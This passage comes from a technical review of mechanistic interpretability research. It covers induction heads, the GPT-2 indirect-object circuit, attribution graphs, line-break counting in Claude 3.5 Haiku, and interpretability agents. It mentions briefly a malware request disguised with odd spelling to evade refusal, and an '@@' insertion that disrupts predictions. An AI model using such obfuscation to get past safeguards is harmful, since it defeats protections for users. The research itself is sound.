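| Ablation | Strong / strong | Strong / medium | None |
| Abstract examples | None | None | Plausibility only |
| Weights | Strong / weak | Strong / none | Medium / none |
| Continuity | None | None | Analogy only |

For large models, the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning therefore depends mainly on the heads forming at the same time as in-context learning improves. Both changes could have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at that moment to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other useful mechanisms. Ablation is the natural way to test this, but they had no ablations of their full-scale models.

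*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later tested the role of induction heads in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Zeroing these heads reduced the two smaller models to chance on a synthetic prediction task and severely impaired the largest. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect, so general damage does not explain the result. But these models are small by current standards, and induction heads should matter most on a task built from recurring sequences of tokens.

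Mechanistic Validity calls the evidence on induction heads "triangulated", but it assesses only the narrower claim that two heads work together to copy. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a variant of this mechanism that also fits the behavioural definition of an induction head. In this variant, an earlier head passes on the position of the current token's previous occurrence, and the induction head attends to the position after it.

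### Tracing the Mary and John circuit

Wang and colleagues had no known formula to look for in the Mary and John task, and GPT-2 small was too large to understand by reading its weights. They started at the model's output and worked backwards. At each step, they used path patching to find heads that affected the part they had just explained, looked at the heads' attention patterns to guess their role, and then tested the guess.

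First, they replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its value from a sentence with three unrelated names. This showed that three heads substantially raise the logit difference and two lower it. All five attend to the names. To test whether the heads copy the names, the researchers passed the vector for a name through each head's output matrices and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was in more than 95% of cases for the three heads that raise the difference, called name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The other two suppress whatever name they attend to.

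The researchers then investigated why the name movers prefer Mary. Using path patching into the name movers' queries, they identified four heads, which attend mainly to the second "John". When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John", so the researchers named the four heads S-inhibition heads.

Wang and colleagues patched in activations from sentences that changed either John's name or the position of its first occurrence. They found that these heads pass on information about both and that position matters more, which attention patterns could not have shown.

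The researchers then traced the S-inhibition heads' input back to heads at the second "John". Path patching identified four important heads, and their attention patterns revealed two types that patching could not distinguish. Two heads attend to the first "John", and two attend to the word after it, as induction heads do. The second pair also behaved like induction heads on repeated random tokens. In this circuit, however, they seem to supply a position rather than a word to copy, so anyone relying only on the usual description of induction heads would have misunderstood their role.

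| Class of head | Path patching showed an effect on | Attention | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | The logits | "to" → Mary | Copies names in over 95% of cases |
| Negative name mover | The logits, in the wrong direction | "to" → names | Suppresses names in 98% of cases |
| S-inhibition | Name movers' queries | "to" → second "John" | Patching shifts name movers' attention |
| Duplicate token | S-inhibition heads' values | Second "John" → first "John" | Finds repeats in random tokens |
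| Induction | S-inhibition heads' values | Second "John" → word after first "John" | Continues repeated random tokens |
| Previous token | Induction heads' keys | Each token → the one before | Same pattern on random tokens |
| Backup name mover | The logits, once the name movers are gone | Varies | None of a single role |

### How well the circuit did

The full circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues set all other heads to their average values on three-name sentences, the logit difference fell by 0.46 from the original 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Every head in the circuit mattered in at least one test, although for some the effect was only about 1% of the original difference.

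They also removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model to see whether the two still gave similar results. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for sets that would make the results differ, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference, so the circuit is missing something that the model can use.

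A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, shows why the researchers needed more than one score. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. But when they removed random sets of heads, the simpler circuit failed much more often than the model did.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict mistakes. If the model finds the answer by suppressing a repeated name, then repeating the correct answer, Mary, as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%. The rate was only 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead, so the extra length did not cause the errors. They admit that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit.

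The explanation left out much of the model. The researchers focused on attention heads and did not work out what the MLPs contribute, though the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. They also did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

### What later studies found

The 87% score depends heavily on how the circuit is tested. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out that Wang and colleagues described a circuit of particular connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Heads inside the circuit could therefore still influence each other through connections the explanation leaves out. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the method as well as the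 circuit. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the circuit, the score fell from 87% to below 50% under some of the methods Miller and colleagues tested.

The assessment rates the circuit "causally suggestive", a lower rating than it gives the other two studies. Its criticism that nobody patched the connection from the duplicate token heads to the S-inhibition heads is wrong, because Wang and colleagues did patch it. Its criticism that they did not check whether the same heads also serve unrelated tasks is fairer.

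The model's accuracy varies between studies. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured 79.7% on its own prompts, while Wang and colleagues originally reported 99.3%. They used 15 sentence templates and only required Mary to score higher than John, so their figures may not apply to other wordings or stricter scoring.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, asked how few attention heads carry the answer. They replaced the activations of a set of heads with those from another sentence and counted how often the answer changed to match that sentence. In GPT-2 small, the smallest set that worked reliably had three heads. The inserted activations already reflect the computation of earlier heads, so this result does not mean that a circuit of 26 heads is too large.

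He and colleagues ran the same test on five models with GPT-2 small's architecture that differed only in their random seed. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate, but the other five each needed only two heads. With a stricter standard for success, the number of heads needed also varied among the five, and in one of them it went from two to three and back during training while accuracy stayed the same. A circuit found in one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even one with the same architecture.

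*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) found more similarity between models by studying subspaces instead of heads. In six models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1, it identified a low-dimensional part of the activations that reversed the model's answer when manipulated. Manipulating the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, never reversed the answer, which illustrates the problem with choosing directions by variance. In five of the models, removing the relevant subspace at only the second "John" or only the final position left much of the ability intact, but removing it at both brought performance close to chance. Models may therefore use different heads and still store the result in a similar way, and whether two models share a mechanism depends partly on the unit of analysis.

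## How are the methods combined in large language models?

Wang and colleagues could test each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, and their task suggested what to look for, such as which name came twice. In a larger model, researchers often don't know what quantities the model computes or where it keeps them. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, faced this problem when they studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line. (Gurnee was also the first author of the later study that introduced the Jacobian lens.)

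Many training texts, such as emails and source code, keep every line within a fixed width. To predict such text, a model has to produce a newline token whenever the next word would not fit. In one of the researchers' prompts, the limit is 50 characters and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which takes up 42 and leaves eight. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so Haiku predicts a newline. If the atomic number is changed from 13 to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits, so Haiku predicts that word instead.

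The model receives tokens as arbitrary symbols, without their character counts. It also has to infer the limit from the earlier lines.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to explain this with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They trained probes for a quantity that combined the position in the line with the line's width, but the model represents the two separately. They also did not expect the model to represent the width only at newline tokens. They made more progress after drawing an attribution graph, which suggested what the model was computing.

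### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the version of attribution graphs that this line of work builds on. They start by training a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, so its features can take the place of the MLP's neurons:

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

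Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, $a^\ell$ lists how active each feature is, and $\hat y^{\,\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Because of the sum, a feature in one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. This shortens the explanation when a model repeats nearly the same feature in consecutive layers.

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only roughly approximates the original. For an 18-layer model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder made the same top prediction as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

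Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a more exact copy for each prompt they study. At every layer and position they add an error term, the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the attention weights and the rescaling steps at the values from that prompt. The copy then has exactly the same activations and output as the model, and the effect of one feature on another is linear:

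$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* in the graph equals the activity of *s* times the weight of its connection to *t*. All the edges into *t* add up to $h_t$, the value of *t* before the threshold. For example, if *t* receives 2.0 from one earlier feature, −0.5 from another and 0.7 from an error term, $h_t$ is 2.2. A researcher can trace the first two contributions further back, but not the 0.7, because error terms have no incoming edges.

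A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. An automatic procedure removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, and the smaller graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

Error terms hide more of the computation on some prompts than on others. In one published graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens, and the rest began at error terms. Another graph covered Claude's refusal of a request for malware that a user had disguised with odd capitals and spelling. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error term, so the graph could not show how the model recognised the request.

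The error terms make the copy's activations match the model's for any transcoder, even a bad one, so the match doesn't show that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. When they ablated features and measured the effects on other features, the effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences estimated from the graph. They also made the same changes in the copy and the model. The effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over subsequent layers.

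Their tests of individual explanations were also coarse. They usually changed several features at once, tried different ranges of layers, and reported the range with the largest effect. This can confirm that a group of features pushes the output in the predicted direction, but it doesn't test the graph's much more precise predictions.

Freezing the attention weights also means that the graph cannot show why a head attends to a particular token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The original graph showed only that information about Sally had moved from her name to the end of the text. Kamath and colleagues used QK attribution to explain why heads attended to her name, and found that the heads responded to features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed these features from what the heads read at "Sally", Haiku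 named other aunts instead.

They had to intervene on between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this result. They suspect that other heads compensated, as in the self-repair Wang and colleagues saw. When they froze the attention of the heads they were not changing, they needed fewer than half as many interventions.

According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability tools, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations have replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs.

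### Finding the character count

For the line-breaking prompt, the graph contained features for the width of the previous line and for the position in the current one. Together, these activated features for the distance to the line limit, which combined with features for the planned word, "aluminum", to produce the newline.

Before they had these labels, Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of features related to newlines, but reading the texts that activated them did not reveal how they differed. So the researchers removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths of 15, 20 and so on up to 150 characters. They then knew the character count at every token and could calculate each feature's average activity at each count. For ten features, this average rose and fell smoothly as the count increased. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about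 45 to 65, and the ranges became wider at higher counts.

The researchers could now train probes for the right quantity. A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. But a linear probe can also succeed on a curve, as long as the curve keeps advancing in one direction, so this result didn't establish that Haiku stores the count along a single direction.

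To see the shape, the researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis to the averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. The averages formed a twisting curve in those six dimensions, and the curve resembled a helix in the first three.

Gurnee and colleagues had now described the same thing both as ten separate features and as one continuous curve. To compare the two descriptions, they rebuilt the activations using only the ten features. The rebuilt activations followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' own directions. Each feature covers a stretch of the curve, and neighbouring stretches overlap. The features are not separate counters, because the relative activity of two or three neighbours gives the position between them.

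The feature dictionary can also divide the curve more finely than is useful. Dictionaries of different sizes divided it into similar stretches, but one contained three features that responded to almost the same counts and differed in the line widths they responded to most strongly. Gurnee and colleagues say that a feature-based explanation can be true but needlessly complicated, and they call the extra work a "complexity tax". The curve was simpler, but they could draw it only because they knew which variable to average over. They had no such variable for the choice of the word "aluminum", so they used features alone to explain it.

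Shinn's warning about waves in principal component plots applies here, since the average activations change gradually with the count. Gurnee and colleagues give a similar mathematical account of the ripples. If many points must each resemble their neighbours and differ from the rest, fitting them into a few dimensions bends the curve through them back on itself. But they also found the ripples without the plot. The similarity between the average activations for two counts fell as the counts moved apart, became negative and then rose again. The directions of the probes and features showed the same pattern.

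None of this proves that Haiku uses the curve, so the researchers tested that by deleting the count subspace, which contains the curve, and separately a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Deleting the count subspace did substantial harm only when the next token was a newline.

They then changed the count itself at the end of the "aluminum" prompt:

$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average activation for a count of *c*. They made this swap in three early layers and adjusted the previous token's count to match. They could change whether Haiku broke the line by varying *c*, even when they altered only the six dimensions. The swap is stronger evidence than the deletion because it changes the behaviour in a predicted direction. It shows that the model uses the subspace, but not that every ripple in the curve matters.

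A curve of roughly the right shape may also not be enough for good performance. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports an average error of 4.6 characters for a model fine-tuned on line breaking, compared with 7.3 when the model was instead trained to arrange its counts on an idealised helix.

### From the count to the newline

Haiku must then compare the count with the line width, which it stores at the newline tokens. The attribution graph pointed to an attention head that reads from the previous newline. QK attribution showed that the head's attention came mainly from pairing a previous line width of 40–60 characters with a current count of 35–50.

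Gurnee and colleagues then used probes again to study the head's weights. They trained one probe for each possible count and one for each possible width, and compared the two sets of directions. In the residual stream, the count and width directions were most alike when the count equaled the width, but even then their cosine similarity was only about 0.25. After the head's query and key matrices transformed the directions, each count direction lined up almost perfectly with the direction for a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the newline when the line is nearly full, whatever the line's width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

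A circle shows why this needs more than one dimension. Place each number *n* at the point $v_n = (\cos\theta n, \sin\theta n)$ and let the head rotate the count by an amount corresponding to ε characters:

$$(R_\varepsilon v_i)\cdot v_k = \cos\big(\theta(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

With ε = 5, the score peaks when the width *k* is five more than the count *i*. If the numbers lay along a single line, the head could only multiply them, and the score would keep growing with both. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but the head acts on it in a similar way.

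One such head does not represent the number of remaining characters precisely enough. The first head the researchers examined had about the same output with 5 characters remaining as with 17. They predicted that the model would need others, and found heads in the same layer with different offsets. Each head's output moves almost along a line as the number of remaining characters changes, but together the outputs trace a curve in two dimensions that separates the possible values. Changing the position on this curve also changed whether Haiku predicted a newline.

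In the later layers, Haiku compares the remaining characters with the length of the next word. Features there activate only when the word is too long. Principal component analysis showed that the two lengths vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from those that do not. On real text, that boundary identified where newlines belonged with an AUROC of 0.91. The researchers acknowledge that this explains only part of the decision, because it does not cover how the model handles words of several tokens.

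They also traced where the count comes from. Heads in the first layer attend to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spread their attention over recent tokens. The attention remaining on the newline therefore indicates roughly how many tokens have passed. Each head outputs an estimate based on an average of about four characters per token, adjusted if the tokens it attends to are unusually long or short. Five of these heads predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reached 0.97. The researchers left out the MLPs, which affected the count about a quarter as much as the attention heads.

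The researchers also used this account to find a way to disrupt the newline prediction. On other texts, some of the counting heads attended to "@@", which marks the start of a changed section in records of code edits. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the line's length, drew the heads' attention and disrupted the prediction. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings, and the newline remained the most likely token with most of them. The few strings that seriously disrupted the prediction came mostly from code, and strings that diverted more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt it more. A researcher would probably not have tried "@@" without first studying the heads.

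The study does not explain how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines into one limit, or what Haiku does when the width changes partway through a document. Haiku was the only model analysed in depth, although Gurnee and colleagues also published attribution graphs of the task for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B.

### Adding two numbers

Ameisen and colleagues had earlier studied addition, a task whose inputs they could list completely. They asked Haiku for sums such as 36 + 59 and plotted when each feature was active across all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for "the second number ends in 9" appears as stripes, and a feature for "the sum is about 92" appears as a diagonal band. Ameisen and colleagues still report numerous mistakes in their initial labels, even though they did not have to guess from example texts as the line-breaking team first did.

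The graph for 36 + 59 had parallel paths. One computed the last digit from 6 and 9, while others estimated the size of the sum with varying precision. Late features combined a final digit of 5 with a total of about 92 to give 95.

The graph also contained features that act like entries in a lookup table, such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Some intermediate step of this kind is unavoidable. A feature's value before its threshold is a sum of one part that depends on the first number and one that depends on the second, so for any such feature *f*:

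$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for both pairs on the left and neither on the right. That is impossible, because if both values on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The model therefore cannot compute a general feature for the sum of the two numbers in one step.

The researchers tested the paths by reversing the sign of groups of features. Reversing the features for the final 6 made the features for a last digit of 5 much weaker but hardly changed those for a sum of about 92. Haiku then answered 98, keeping the tens digit and giving the last digit of 9 + 9. That fits the graph, but when they suppressed the features for the final 9 instead, Haiku answered 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning would suggest (6 + 6 ends in 2). The experiment supports the claim that the two paths are separate, but not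 a precise account of what happens when one of them fails.

Addition, too, has a geometric description as well as one based on features. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark began with the representations of numbers in language models and found low-dimensional subspaces for a number's size and for its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. They interpreted this as a version of the clock algorithm. The last-digit features fit that account, since a last digit is a remainder after division by 10. But some important features respond to sums that begin with certain digits, and waves cannot describe these. Nobody has matched the two descriptions of addition as closely as those in the line-breaking study, where ten features were enough to rebuild the curve.

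### A five-stage protocol

The researchers who studied line breaking chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) instead proposes a fixed sequence of stages and applies it to the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. In the first stage, "probe design", researchers write down what would count as a finding before running any experiments. Despite its name, this stage does not involve training a probe.

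| Stage | What Munigety did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Probe design | Stated hypotheses in advance | Seven hypotheses |
| 2. Feature extraction | Trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 9 at the final "to" | At least one feature for each of 16 names |
| 3. Causal validation | Patched heads and ablated features | One head restored the whole gap; removing a feature had a small effect |
| 4. Robustness | Changed the nouns, names and sentence form | Heads had the same effect; features had less |
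| 5. Deployment | Used the features as alarms | Perfect scores on the chosen test |

Munigety patched heads before extracting features, and used the results to choose where to train the autoencoder. Head L9H9 had the largest effect, with a normalised recovery of 1.02. It is one of the three name movers that Wang and colleagues identified, and the other two also had positive effects.

Patching recovered mainly the last step of the known circuit, although Munigety concludes that it recovered the circuit as a whole. The clean and corrupted sentences contained different names, but the repeated name was in the same position in both, so patching could not reveal the heads that pass on that position. Wang and colleagues had found that the position of the repeated name matters more than its identity. Munigety also calls L10H7, which had a recovery of −0.54, a backup head, although Wang and colleagues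 classed it as a negative name mover.

The autoencoder's features appeared to distinguish the answer from the repeated name. The Mary feature, for instance, was strongly active when Mary was the answer and only weakly active when Mary was the repeated name. But ablating one of these features lowered the logit difference by an average of only 0.67, from about 3.7, on prompts where its name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts.

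GPT-2 still answered 98.4% of prompts correctly after the fifteen most selective features were ablated together, which Munigety takes as evidence that the model has redundant ways of finding the answer. This test is weaker than it appears, because the ten most selective features belong to ten different names, so most of the ablated features would have been irrelevant to any one prompt. If all 16 names are equally common, removing one feature for each of ten names should lower the average logit difference by about 10/16 × 0.67 = 0.42, close to the measured fall of 0.39. Testing for redundancy would require removing every feature the autoencoder finds for a single name.

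Munigety also found that more selective features tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. With only ten features, this could be due to chance (*p* is about 0.09). The feature for Dan does not fit the pattern, since it was the least selective of the ten but had the third-smallest effect.

The earlier results had to be revised after the fourth stage, in which Munigety changed the sentences to the form "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, it was John who handed a drink to". L9H9 still had a recovery of 0.96, and the name features were almost as active as before, but the average effect of ablating a feature fell from 0.89 to 0.42. Checking only that the features still responded to their names would not have revealed this drop.

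The size of the fall is uncertain because the effects the paper reports for the original sentences differ between two stages. The average effect is 0.67 in one stage and 0.89 in the other, and the effect for the feature named after Sid is 0.34 in one and 0.85 in the other.

For eight names that were not in the autoencoder's training data, none of the ten chosen features was the most active. One other feature was the most active for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, and another for Peter and Paul. The close match between features and names was therefore partly a result of training on 2,000 prompts that contained only 16 names.

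In the last stage, each feature separated prompts where its name was the answer from prompts where the name did not appear, with an AUROC of 1.00. Searching the text for the name would work equally well. Using assumed costs and error rates, Munigety estimates that an alarm based on these features could cut the cost of a customer-service system's errors from $1,000 to $8.96 per thousand queries. But that estimate depends on the alarm detecting wrong answers, and the test only measured whether it detects a name.

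Testing separately whether a feature responds and whether it affects the output is worth copying in other studies. Munigety also suggests that features with real but small effects are typical of large language models, but the evidence comes from one researcher's experiments on one small model and one sentence pattern, with an autoencoder of only 1,024 features. In addition, one of the hypotheses stated in advance allowed for three outcomes (the features are necessary, they contribute, or they have no effect), so no result could have contradicted it.

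A fixed sequence also depends on knowing what to measure. Munigety could state hypotheses about names because Wang and colleagues had already mapped the circuit. The line-breaking researchers could not have written down a prediction to test until they had explored the features and learned that the count and the width were separate quantities.

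## Can AI agents choose and combine the methods?

In an interpretability agent, a language model chooses the experiments step by step, as the line-breaking researchers did. The model receives a question and tools, which are programs that run methods such as patching and return the results as text. After each result, the model either runs another experiment or gives an answer.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built a simple agent of this kind on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it one component of a published circuit at a time, along with 20 example prompts and tools for attention patterns, patching, the logit lens and looking up token positions. Its instructions required it to use patching. In each round, the agent interpreted the latest results, proposed several hypotheses about the component's role and designed experiments to choose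 between them. For example, to test whether one head in the Mary and John circuit responded only to giving, it wrote sentences ending in "talked to". On average, it made 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds for each component.

Agents can also chain methods. Barez and colleagues describe an agent that trains a probe for gender, then intervenes on the probe's direction to test whether the model uses it. But they report that current mechanistic tools, such as activation oracles, have not given agents a clear advantage.

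### Mechanist

Wang, Fang and colleagues introduced a system with a much larger set of tools, 32 methods in eleven families, in *Mechanist* (August 2026). (They are not the group that studied the Mary and John task.) The user describes a topic, and four agents take turns to propose hypotheses, run experiments, verify the results and decide what to revise. The system searches for ideas in a database of about 13,000 interpretability studies and another of 43 million papers from 26 fields.

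| Family | What the methods do | Noted use or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | Translate activations into words | Needs activations in a format close to the output's |
| Magnitude analysis | Rank components by the size of weights or activations | A large value may not matter to the behaviour |
| Representation and parameter analysis | Find a direction or weight change for a concept and steer with it | Needs a baseline for comparison |
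| Probing | Predict a labelled property from activations | Needs a follow-up intervention |
| Feature dictionary learning | Train sparse autoencoders, transcoders and similar tools | Expensive to train, cheap to use |
| Gradient detection | Rank parts by how sensitive the output is to them | Misses effects that later layers cancel or amplify |
| Causal attribution | Patch, ablate or estimate the effect of patching | Depends on the chosen inputs and controls |
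| Circuit discovery | Search for a few connections that reproduce a behaviour | Needs testing on new inputs |
| SHAP | Divide credit for an output among input features | Often approximate |
| Neural feature learning | Find the directions a layer emphasises | Links trained networks to mathematical theory |
| Multimodal interpretability | Describe units of vision models in words | Depends on the chosen vocabulary |

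Attention patterns and principal component analysis do not have families of their own.

In Mechanist, the experiment agent chooses methods by reading written guidance rather than following a formula. Each family of methods has a guide to its strengths, limits and suitable uses, and each method has code, instructions and a list of common failures and remedies. If a method fails, the agent can find other settings or an alternative method in the notes. The guides also recommend narrowing the candidates with rankings that need little compute before running compute-heavy patching, and following up probe findings with interventions.

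Wang, Fang and colleagues present four case studies, all run on Claude Opus 4.7. In one, Mechanist steered a model that generates DNA, using a sparse autoencoder feature for a protein shape called the alpha helix. The average predicted helix content rose from 43.8% to 56.6%, compared with 43.2% when steering with a random feature. Another was about training data and covered only behaviour. The other two are about how language models keep facts separate from people's beliefs.

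Given "James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles", a model should still answer "New Jersey" when asked about reality, but "Los Angeles" when asked what James thinks. To find the heads responsible, Mechanist scored every weight by how strongly the right answer depends on it:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left(\frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a weight and *s*(*x*) is the log-probability of the right answer to question *x*. Mechanist combined the scores within each head, dropped heads that also mattered for plain factual questions, and set the outputs of the top remaining heads to zero. Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, had the following accuracies.

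| Heads removed | Questions about James's belief | Questions about reality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| L4H1 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| L9H1, L7H5 and L12H1 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

Mechanist accepted a set of heads only if removing it lowered accuracy on the target questions by at least 0.30 and did clearly more harm than removing random sets of the same size. Accuracy on the other questions could fall by no more than 0.10, and the model's performance on ordinary text had to stay almost the same. Mechanist then trained a probe to recognise the type of question and amplified the matching heads. This raised overall accuracy by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for a hint in the prompt.

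The ablations show that these heads matter, but not that they are "belief heads". Each question had two possible answers. Without the last three heads, the model chose the answer stated in the prompt for 79% of the questions about reality and all of those about belief. These heads may therefore favour known facts over whatever the prompt states, whether or not anyone believes it. The model could also answer the belief questions by continuing a repeated phrase, as an induction head does. Ablating random heads does not test for this, and neither do the plain factual questions, which contained no conflicting statement. A useful test would be to include a false statement in the prompt without attributing it to anyone. The result for L4H1 fits the copying explanation less well, because removing a head that copies from the prompt should have improved the answers about reality.

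### Checking Mechanist's findings

Mechanist's verification agent checks the data, the metrics, and whether each reported result comes from a completed experiment. It retests supported findings with other methods, datasets or models. If it finds a problem, another agent gets a review from GPT-5.4 and sends either the hypothesis or the experiment back for revision.

Repeating the belief study on other models gave mixed results. Mechanist found a single head for belief questions in several models, but could not clearly localise the ability in Pythia-410M. For questions about reality, it needed 25 heads in both Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B. These results better support a similar division of labour in some models than a single shared mechanism.

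These checks are not fully independent, because the same language model proposes, runs and verifies the experiments. Barez and colleagues warn that automated systems can repeat the same systematic error in everything they analyse. The published account also needs human checking. In the training-data study, the main text names Qwen3.5-9B as the model that generated the data, but the appendix names Qwen2.5-7B. The discrepancy matters because, in the standard version of that experiment, the model that generates the data and the model trained on it start from the same base.

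Wang, Fang and colleagues also tested whether Mechanist could reproduce claims from 16 recent papers without access to the papers or their code. Three human experts scored its data use, experimental design, execution and analysis from 83% to 92%. These scores were roughly 9 to 13 points higher than those of Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. One reason was that Mechanist used separate data to choose the strength of an intervention, while Claude Code used a fixed value. Mechanist's lead was smaller when language models did the scoring.

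This is good evidence that the library and guides help an agent run experiments. But each system was given the claim it was supposed to confirm, and the scoring rewarded results that either agreed with the original paper or came with a plausible explanation for the difference. Adding false claims to the test would show whether Mechanist can also reject them.

### Matching a published circuit

Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six circuits that human researchers had already explained, including two versions of the Mary and John circuit. Another model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the published roles. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than its underlying language model did when given a fixed set of results in a single request. By this measure, designing its own experiments did not clearly help the agent.

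One problem was that Claude could recall part of the Mary and John circuit from memory. When the researchers asked about the circuit without giving it any results, Claude correctly listed the three name movers and the four S-inhibition heads, but added two wrong heads to the duplicate token group. During the analysis itself, it never mentioned recognising the task, and it usually avoided the paper's terms.

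To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, the researchers mixed real results with shuffled ones:

$$\text{result shown} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{real} + \alpha\times\text{shuffled}$$

Performance on the Mary and John task fell substantially only when α exceeded 0.7, so memory cannot fully explain the results. Performance could have stayed stable below that point because of memory or because the real pattern was still visible. For example, if a head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.8 and α is 0.6, 0.32 remains on "Mary" and 0.48 moves to a random position. Over many prompts, the agent could still notice that the correct name recurs.

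A model can also guess well without having seen the answer. Claude didn't recognise a task about which object is in which box, but it still proposed steps much like the published ones. Guessing is even easier for the circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". All eight heads in the published explanation find the starting year, and all four MLPs raise the scores of later years. An agent that assumed heads fetch information and MLPs process it would classify all twelve components correctly without running an experiment.

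The published answers can also be wrong or incomplete, so an agent that describes a head accurately could lose marks. One head in Pythia-160M was labelled a "previous token head", but Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. In the box task, one head that was supposed to fetch the right object attended most to that object in 2% of 500 examples.

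Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that does not use published explanations. They swapped the weights of two heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed, assuming that heads with the same function should be interchangeable. On a scale from −1 to 1, a grouping scores above 0 if heads are closer, by this measure, to others in their group than to heads in other groups. The published groups scored 0.02 to 0.21, the agent's averaged −0.13 to 0.07, and random ones averaged −0.28 to −0.18. The measure tests the grouping, but not the description of what each group does.

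Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, reduced the problem of memory by using 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs. The programs gave them the correct role of each of 163 components. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role and tests it with an intervention, then tries again if the test refutes it.

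| Model running HyVE | Correct role category | Quality of role description (0–1) | Correct overall task | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The descriptions are the most informative measure. There were only five role categories, and always choosing the most common one would score 44%. HyVE also saw examples of each network's inputs and outputs, so it might have inferred the overall task without understanding any component. The stronger models usually formed reasonable hypotheses but wrote incomplete tests, ran into code errors or left the question unresolved. Newer models may do better.

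### How one patching result could mislead an agent

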